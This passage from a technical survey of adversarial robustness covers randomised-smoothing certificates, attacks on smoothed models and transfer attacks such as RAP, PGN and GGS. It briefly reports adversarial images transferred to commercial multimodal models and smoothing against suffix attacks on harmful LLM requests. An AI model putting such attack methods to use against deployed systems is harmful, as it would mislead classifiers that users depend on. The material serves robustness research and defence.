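Cao and Gong's vote has no guarantee. Randomised smoothing, a defence that takes the vote over Gaussian noise instead of a box, does. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a smoothed model whose label at x is the one that the ordinary model is most likely to give x plus noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If that label has probability p > ½, the smoothed model gives the same label everywhere within an L2 distance of

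R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.64.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues find the ordinary model for which a disturbance δ lowers the label's probability most, given p. This model has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the disturbance lowers the label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ < R. For every other model with the same p, the probability is at least this high, so the guarantee holds for any network. It is also tight, because no larger radius can be proved from p alone.

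Computing p exactly for a neural network is impossible, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per image. Their best model for a radius of 0.5 classified 49% of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

The formula also applies to a wrong label. If p = 0.95 for the wrong label at an adversarial image and σ = 0.5, the smoothed model gives that label everywhere within 0.82 of the image. The certificate therefore establishes an adversarial region of the smoothed model, apart from a small risk of sampling error. The ordinary model may still give the right label at some points in that region.

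| Property | What must hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, random noise | Most noisy copies of x get the label | Samples |
| Ordinary model, worst disturbance | Every x + s gets the label | Exact solver or verifier |
| Smoothed model, worst disturbance | The most common label stays the same at every x + s | Samples and the formula for R |

### PARADE's centres against smoothed models

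Dimitrov and colleagues used these certificates to compare attacks. They measured an attack's strength as the radius around the adversarial image within which the smoothed model is certified to predict the wrong class. They took the midpoints of the boxes from PARADE and from uniform shrinking, projected them into an L2 budget, and compared them with the individual PGD attacks. The table gives average strengths as a fraction of PARADE's. The last column shows the strength that only 5% of the individual attacks exceeded.

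| Network | Uniform shrinking | Individual attacks, mean | Individual attacks, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 units | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

On average, PARADE's centres were about two to six times as strong as the alternatives. Dimitrov and colleagues conjecture that adversarial examples are more densely packed around these centres. The proofs cannot explain this result. By the earlier formula, a box around a 28 × 28 image needs a radius of about 4σ to contain the noise 95% of the time. The team trained these networks with σ = 0.15, so the radius would have to be 0.6, more than half the range from black to white. Most of the noisy copies used in the vote must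 therefore have been outside the proved boxes.

The test also favoured PARADE. Dimitrov and colleagues chose the σ that made PARADE's centres strongest and used it for every attack, because tuning it for each individual attack would have taken too much computation. The gap would also narrow, to between 1.6 and 2.7 times, if a tester certified many individual attacks and kept one at the top-5% level.

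All the attacks in this comparison targeted the ordinary network, and the team then measured how well the results worked on the smoothed model. The experiment suggests that the centre of a region withstands averaging better than a typical PGD point, but it doesn't show that PARADE would beat an attack designed for the smoothed model.

### Attacking the smoothed model directly

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which makes 400 noisy copies of an image and adjusts the image to lower the copies' average loss for a wrong label. Expectation over transformation averages in the same way, which leaves it open to rare failures. Averaging suits the Shadow Attack because the smoothed model's label depends only on how often the noisy copies get each label.

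The Shadow Attack penalises rough patterns and colour shifts rather than setting a norm budget, so its changes can be large in norm but hard to notice. On CIFAR-10 with noise σ = 0.5, the certified radius averaged 0.65 for the wrong labels given to attack images, compared with 0.47 for the labels of unmodified images. On ImageNet, the averages were almost equal at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 the attack's average was smaller, at 0.38 compared with 0.61. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes on ImageNet, which may have weakened the attack.

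These certificates were correct, because each attacked image lay in a ball of inputs to which the classifier gave the same wrong label. So a large certified radius is not evidence that the label is right.

Attacks under an L2 budget must go beyond the certified radius R of the clean image. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* reports that Cohen and colleagues' own attack on ImageNet succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5R and 53% at 2R. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack guided by the certificates. Its median adversarial change was on average 24% smaller than the next best attack's.

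### Where smoothing stands now

OptMargin left Cao and Gong's vote with almost no protection, but smoothing is still widely used because it works with any classifier, however large. Much of its recent progress comes from cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report that one off-the-shelf system of this kind reaches a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1, compared with 49% and 37% for Cohen and colleagues. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved on earlier denoising methods by training the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's errors.

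Raising the noise level σ still allows certification at larger radii but lowers accuracy on clean images. With σ = 0.5, the off-the-shelf system classifies 74.4% of clean images correctly but certifies none at radius 2. With σ = 1, it certifies 24% at that radius, but its clean accuracy drops to 56%. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed model to choose σ for each input, and their certificate extends only as far as both models' predictions provably stay the same. Their method takes 22.6 seconds per input on one graphics card, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

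According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing still certifies only small radii and lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs. An L2 radius of 1 covers changes of about 25 levels to each of 100 pixel values. If every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph can change, the same radius guarantees only an L∞ box in which each value changes by up to two-thirds of a level. A different kind of noise may not solve this. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites a proof that smoothing high-dimensional images for general norms can require so much noise that the classifier becomes trivial.

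*LipNeXt* (2026) also objects to smoothing's small risk of false certificates and to the thousands of model runs it needs per image. It scales a deterministic alternative, networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant K, to billions of parameters. The earlier shortcut through high confidence becomes much more useful on such a network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) keeps smoothing but proposes proxy certificates that require less computation.

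Average results can hide inputs that are much less robust. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes an audit that planted special examples in a smoothed model's training data. These examples had an average certified radius of 0.061, compared with 0.449 for regular examples, although overall robust accuracy changed little. The audit did not break any certificate, but it shows why a tester should also look at the inputs with the smallest radii.

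Researchers have also extended smoothing beyond image classifiers. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies it to perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints for matching altered copies of an image. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to attacks that append text to a harmful request, and warns against certifying too large a radius. Adding "Do not answer this" can make a harmful request harmless, so the correct label may change within the certified region.

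## Whether a region carries over to another model

The searches described so far find regions for one network with fixed weights. But developers retrain and replace their networks, and an attacker without access to the target has to search on a substitute, the source model, and hope that the result transfers. A region leaves a margin for differences between the models, which a single adversarial point lacks. If the second model's decision boundary is shifted from the first's by less than the radius ρ, the centre of the region stays on the wrong side. However, the size of the shift can depend on where the centre lies. Maragno and colleagues use this to show that no radius guarantees transfer for every input, however small the change in the model.

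Their model has two input coordinates and the margin m(x) = x₂ − 1, so it gives the target label to everything above the line x₂ = 1. If x₀ = (75, 0) and ρ = 0.5, the nearest centre is (75, 1.5). Now suppose that retraining changes the weight on x₁ from 0 to −0.01. The margin at the centre becomes

−0.01 · 75 + 1.5 − 1 = −0.25,

and the model gives the right label again. The line has tilted slightly around (0, 1), which raises it by 0.75 at x₁ = 75, more than the region's radius. The top of the region, at x₂ = 2, is still above the new line. With a clean input at x₁ = 125, the line would rise by 1.25 and nothing of the region would remain. (The paper's own coordinates contain a sign error. They amount to x₁ = 25 here, where the line rises by only 0.25 and the centre survives.)

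If the weight changes by 0.001, the same failure requires x₁ = 750, so the example doesn't mean that any given region fails after an arbitrarily small change. Keeping pixels between 0 and 1 also limits how far an image can lie from the origin. In a linear model of a 28 × 28 image, the centre of an L2 region with ρ = 0.5 has a margin of at least 0.5‖w‖₂. A weight change Δw alters that margin by at most ‖Δw‖₂‖x‖₂, and ‖x‖₂ is at most 28, so the centre stays adversarial if ‖Δw‖₂ is up to 0.5/28, or 1.8%, of ‖w‖₂. Rounding the weights or light retraining may stay within that limit, but a network that someone else trained from scratch will not.

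### Searching for flat areas of high loss

Most of the evidence that regions help with transfer comes from attacks on image classifiers. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, suggest that ordinary attacks transfer badly because they stop at a sharp optimum, which a slight change in the model can move out from under them. Their attack, RAP, solves

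minimise over ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε the value of [ max over ‖n‖∞ ≤ ρ of L(x + n, t) ],

where L is low when the source model gives the label t. This is problem B with a loss in place of the margin, and RAP approaches it with the alternating gradient steps described earlier. A late-start version runs 100 of its 400 rounds as an ordinary attack first, because a candidate that doesn't yet fool the source model gains little from protection.

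The baseline was I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random start. With ResNet-50 as the source, adding RAP raised the share of images that fooled Inception-v3 from 34.6% to 57.0%, and the share that fooled DenseNet-121 from 79.2% to 91.5%. But with VGG-16 as the source, adding RAP hardly changed the share that fooled ResNet-50, which went from 53.7% to 53.0%.

Getting a chosen wrong label is much harder. For examples made on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, RAP raised the targeted success rate from 4.5% to 9.5%, or to 14.3% with the late start. Combining RAP with momentum and several image transformations gave far higher rates, but only 7.4% on a vision transformer, compared with 3.3% without RAP. Against Google's Cloud Vision service, the combination succeeded on 342 of 500 images, compared with 232 without RAP. An image counted as a success if the target class, or one close to it in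 meaning, was among the ten labels the service returned.

RAP uses the same formula as region search, but it usually cannot produce a region of the stated radius. Such a region can exist only if the budget ε is larger than the radius ρ, and Qin and colleagues set both to 16/255 in most of their tests. They also tried values of ρ up to 20/255 and found that larger values generally improved transfer. The bad neighbours evidently improve the direction of the search even when no region of that radius can exist. The success rates are only for the image itself, and nobody measured a radius on the target models.

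Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalise steepness directly. Their attack, PGN, starts from the objective

maximise over ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε the value of J(x) − λ · [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ζ of ‖∇J(x′)‖₂ ],

where J is the loss for the correct label and λ the weight of the penalty. The earlier shortcut through high confidence explains why this might work, with the largest gradient norm around x as the constant K. PGN tries to raise the loss and lower K together, but it replaces the inner maximum with random samples, so it proves no bound.

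Computing the exact gradient of PGN's gradient-norm penalty requires second derivatives. PGN avoids them by averaging the gradient at a random neighbour with the gradient one step downhill from that neighbour. The downhill point is a one-step approximation of RAP's bad neighbour. When I-FGSM examples made on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-v4, computing the penalty's gradient exactly raised the success rate from 27.8% to 39.2%, while PGN's approximation reached 37.9% in a fifth of the time.

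In the main comparison, also from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, RAP succeeded on 84.5% of images and PGN on 90.6%. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM, succeeded on 51.0%. On an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet, the rates were 31.9% for RAP, 45.3% for PGN and 10.9% for MI-FGSM. Based on the paper's settings, PGN computes 400 gradients per image and RAP about 3,400, so PGN's higher success rates did not come from more computation.

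*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas. The method draws random neighbours, moves each to a point with lower loss within a small ball of its own, and then maximises the average loss minus a multiple of its standard deviation. It finds the lower-loss points using gradients from earlier rounds, so this step adds no gradient computations. The method becomes RAP with one neighbour and a ball as large as the whole neighbourhood, and it approximates PGN with balls of radius zero and a small neighbourhood.

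### How the attacks compare in 2026

Papers on transfer attacks often leave out comparisons with strong competing attacks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) therefore tested many attacks under the same conditions and found that several newer ones did worse than a baseline from 2021. The table shows untargeted success with ResNet-50 as the source, 1,000 images and an L∞ budget of 16/255. The paper's averages include ResNet-50 itself, whereas the mean here covers only the seven other undefended models. DiffPure is a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model.

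| Attack | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Mean of seven unseen models | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% | 13.3% |
| RAP | 87.8% | 23.8% | 58.4% | 21.0% |
| PGN | 88.7% | 50.1% | 75.7% | 44.5% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.5% | 88.9% |

MEF uses the conditional sampling of Qiu and colleagues and was the best of the attacks that only change how they compute the gradient. OPS beat MEF easily. It averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, much as expectation over transformation does, and doesn't search for a worst neighbour. The best available attack on an unseen model is therefore closer to an average-case method than to region search. The table doesn't compare efficiency, because one round of OPS or MEF takes far more computation than one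 round of I-FGSM.

### Why flatness is not enough

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory connecting flatness with transfer. Two later analyses suggest that the connection is limited. Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, derive a bound on transfer and use it to challenge the common belief that flatter adversarial examples transfer better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, some of whom had worked on RAP, bound the expected attack loss on the target models by three main terms:

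- the attack loss on the source models;
- the sharpness of that loss around the adversarial example;
- the difference between the source models and the target models.

Searching for a flat area on one source model reduces only the first two. The two-coordinate model misclassifies everything beyond a line and everything in a small disc on the other side of x₀. If a second model has the same line but no disc, regions beyond the line carry over intact, but regions in the disc do not, however flat the first model's loss was there. A tester who sees only the first model can't tell which failures the second one shares.

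Zheng and colleagues present their attack, DRAP, as a correction of RAP. DRAP selects source models with different weaknesses and, for each one, finds a separate nearby point where the attack works poorly. They report clear improvements over 23 other attacks.

Flat-seeking attacks can also give up too much of the loss they are supposed to maximise. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that PGN flattened the loss but lowered its peak. They attribute this to random neighbours, whose gradients point in inconsistent directions. Their attack, GGS, places each new neighbour a random distance along the previous one's gradient. The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the source model, including averages over eight unseen models.

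| Attack | Source model, targeted | Unseen models, untargeted | Unseen models, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 98.1% | 28.6% | 0.0% |
| RAP | 26.4% | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| PGN | 49.5% | 73.8% | 1.5% |
| GGS | 90.7% | 79.9% | 8.5% |

In targeted mode, RAP and PGN mostly failed even on the model they were attacking. A flat area where the wrong class nearly has the highest score doesn't help someone who needs the label t. The low targeted success rates on unseen models apply to most regions in the verification literature, because those regions have a fixed target class.

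Using several source models helps attacks carry over. Niu and colleagues made untargeted GGS images against three open classifiers together and tested them on five commercial multimodal models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The commercial models averaged 48% accuracy on these images, compared with 79% on clean images and 66% on images made with RAP.

### One input for several networks

If the model is uncertain, the tester can include that uncertainty in the optimisation problem. *Towards Robust Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks* (Rambau and Richter, 2025) extends Fischetti and Jo's exact search to a list of networks. It keeps their L1 distance and 20% lead for the target class, but requires that lead in every network on the list. The mixed-integer program contains one copy of each network, and all the copies share the same pixels. The master problem in exact region search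 also contains several network copies, but they all have the same weights and each has a different disturbance.

They compare two ways of choosing the list of networks. The inner method adds small random changes to the weights of one known network. The outer method trains new networks from scratch with the same data and procedure, and keeps those whose class probabilities on 50 training images are close enough to the known network's.

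The two methods describe very different sets of models. Retraining a network on one extra image moved its weights by less than 0.1 in L1 distance. Networks trained from scratch had weights 890 to 970 away from the original's, though all of them classified about 84% to 85% of the test images correctly. One reason for the large distances is that the order of units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so swapping two units along with their connections can change the list of weights a great deal without changing any output.

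The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing, and networks with three hidden layers of eight units each. For one picture from each of the ten classes, Rambau and Richter computed an ordinary adversarial example for the known network, and a robust one of each kind using the known network and five sampled networks. They then tested the results on 15 new networks trained from scratch. The table gives averages over the ten pictures.

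| Example | Mean L1 distance | Mean solving time | Target class on fresh networks | Any wrong class on fresh networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.1 | 8 s | 6% | 44% |
| Inner method | 11.1 | 505 s | 6% | 44% |
| Outer method | 17.2 | 8,747 s | 42% | 75% |

Adding five retrained networks raised the targeted rate sevenfold, but required 55% more distance and about a thousand times as much computation. The solving time varied from five minutes to more than eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the picture, ranging from 7% to 67% of the fresh networks. The ordinary examples look better in the last column, but that column includes any pictures that a network would have misclassified without an attack.

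The inner method gave no benefit in this test. Every ordinary example already fooled all 15 networks with slightly altered weights, so the required 20% lead was enough protection, and the inner method barely moved the solutions.

Some of the outer method's advantage may come from moving further past the boundary. Rambau and Richter did not compare the method with an ordinary example at the same distance or with a higher required lead. Such a comparison would show how much the extra networks contribute.

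They also ran a blind test in which they treated one network's weights as secret. They could run this network to check whether a newly trained network behaved similarly, but left it out of the optimisation. The outer method's examples got the target label on 2 of 10 pictures, compared with 1 of 10 for ordinary examples from another network and none for the inner method. If the true rate were 42% for every picture, two or fewer hits would occur about one time in seven, so the result neither confirms nor rules out the earlier figure. The researchers call the test preliminary. The most encouraging result is that the secret network gave the target class a probability above 30% for four of the outer method's pictures, while the probabilities for the ordinary examples were close to zero except for their one hit.

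### Every network within a distance

A sample of networks cannot show whether another, equally plausible network would give the right label. Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023) resolve this for small weight changes in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*. They want to give a rejected applicant advice that still works after the lender updates its model, so their uncertainty set contains every network whose weights differ from the current ones by no more than a chosen amount.

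PROPLACE, a method by Jiang and colleagues, follows the same loop as exact region search, but its list holds networks instead of input disturbances. They prove that the loop converges and that the final explanation works for the whole set of networks. They also require the explanation to resemble the training data, so that the applicant gets advice a real person could follow.

The proof covers only the chosen set of networks. The distances Rambau and Richter measured suggest that a set wide enough to include networks trained from scratch would also include vast numbers of useless ones, and that no input could get the intended classification from all of them. PROPLACE therefore suits periodic updates to a known model, while sampling is more realistic for a model someone else trained.

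### What each kind of region protects against

An input region protects against changes to x after the tester chooses it and before the model receives it, such as rounding, sensor noise or an applicant earning slightly more than advised. A model region, meaning a set of networks that all give x the wrong label, protects against changes to the model, such as compressed weights, an update or a different training run.

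An input that stays misclassified under small changes to the model may still be classified correctly after a small change to the input. In the example with margin x₂ − 1, the centre (0, 1.02) has a margin of 0.02. Changing the weights by up to 0.01 each lowers this by at most 0.0102, to 0.0098, so the label stays wrong, but moving the input down by 0.03 corrects it. At (75, 1.5), the input could move by 0.5 and stay misclassified, but a weight change of 0.01 could correct the label.

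A tester who expects both the network and the disturbance to vary has to require the wrong label for every combination of the two. An exact search needs a copy of the network for each combination, so six networks and eleven disturbances need 66 copies. A gradient search can handle larger models by looking for the worst neighbour on each network separately, as DRAP does, and then moving the region's centre to improve the worst result.

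Whichever method produced the candidate, the tester should try it on networks not used in the search, and repeat the check for exceptions around it on each one. By the rule of three, success on all 15 of 15 new networks shows only that the candidate fails on fewer than about 20% of networks trained in the same way. This result does not extend to networks with a different architecture or training data.
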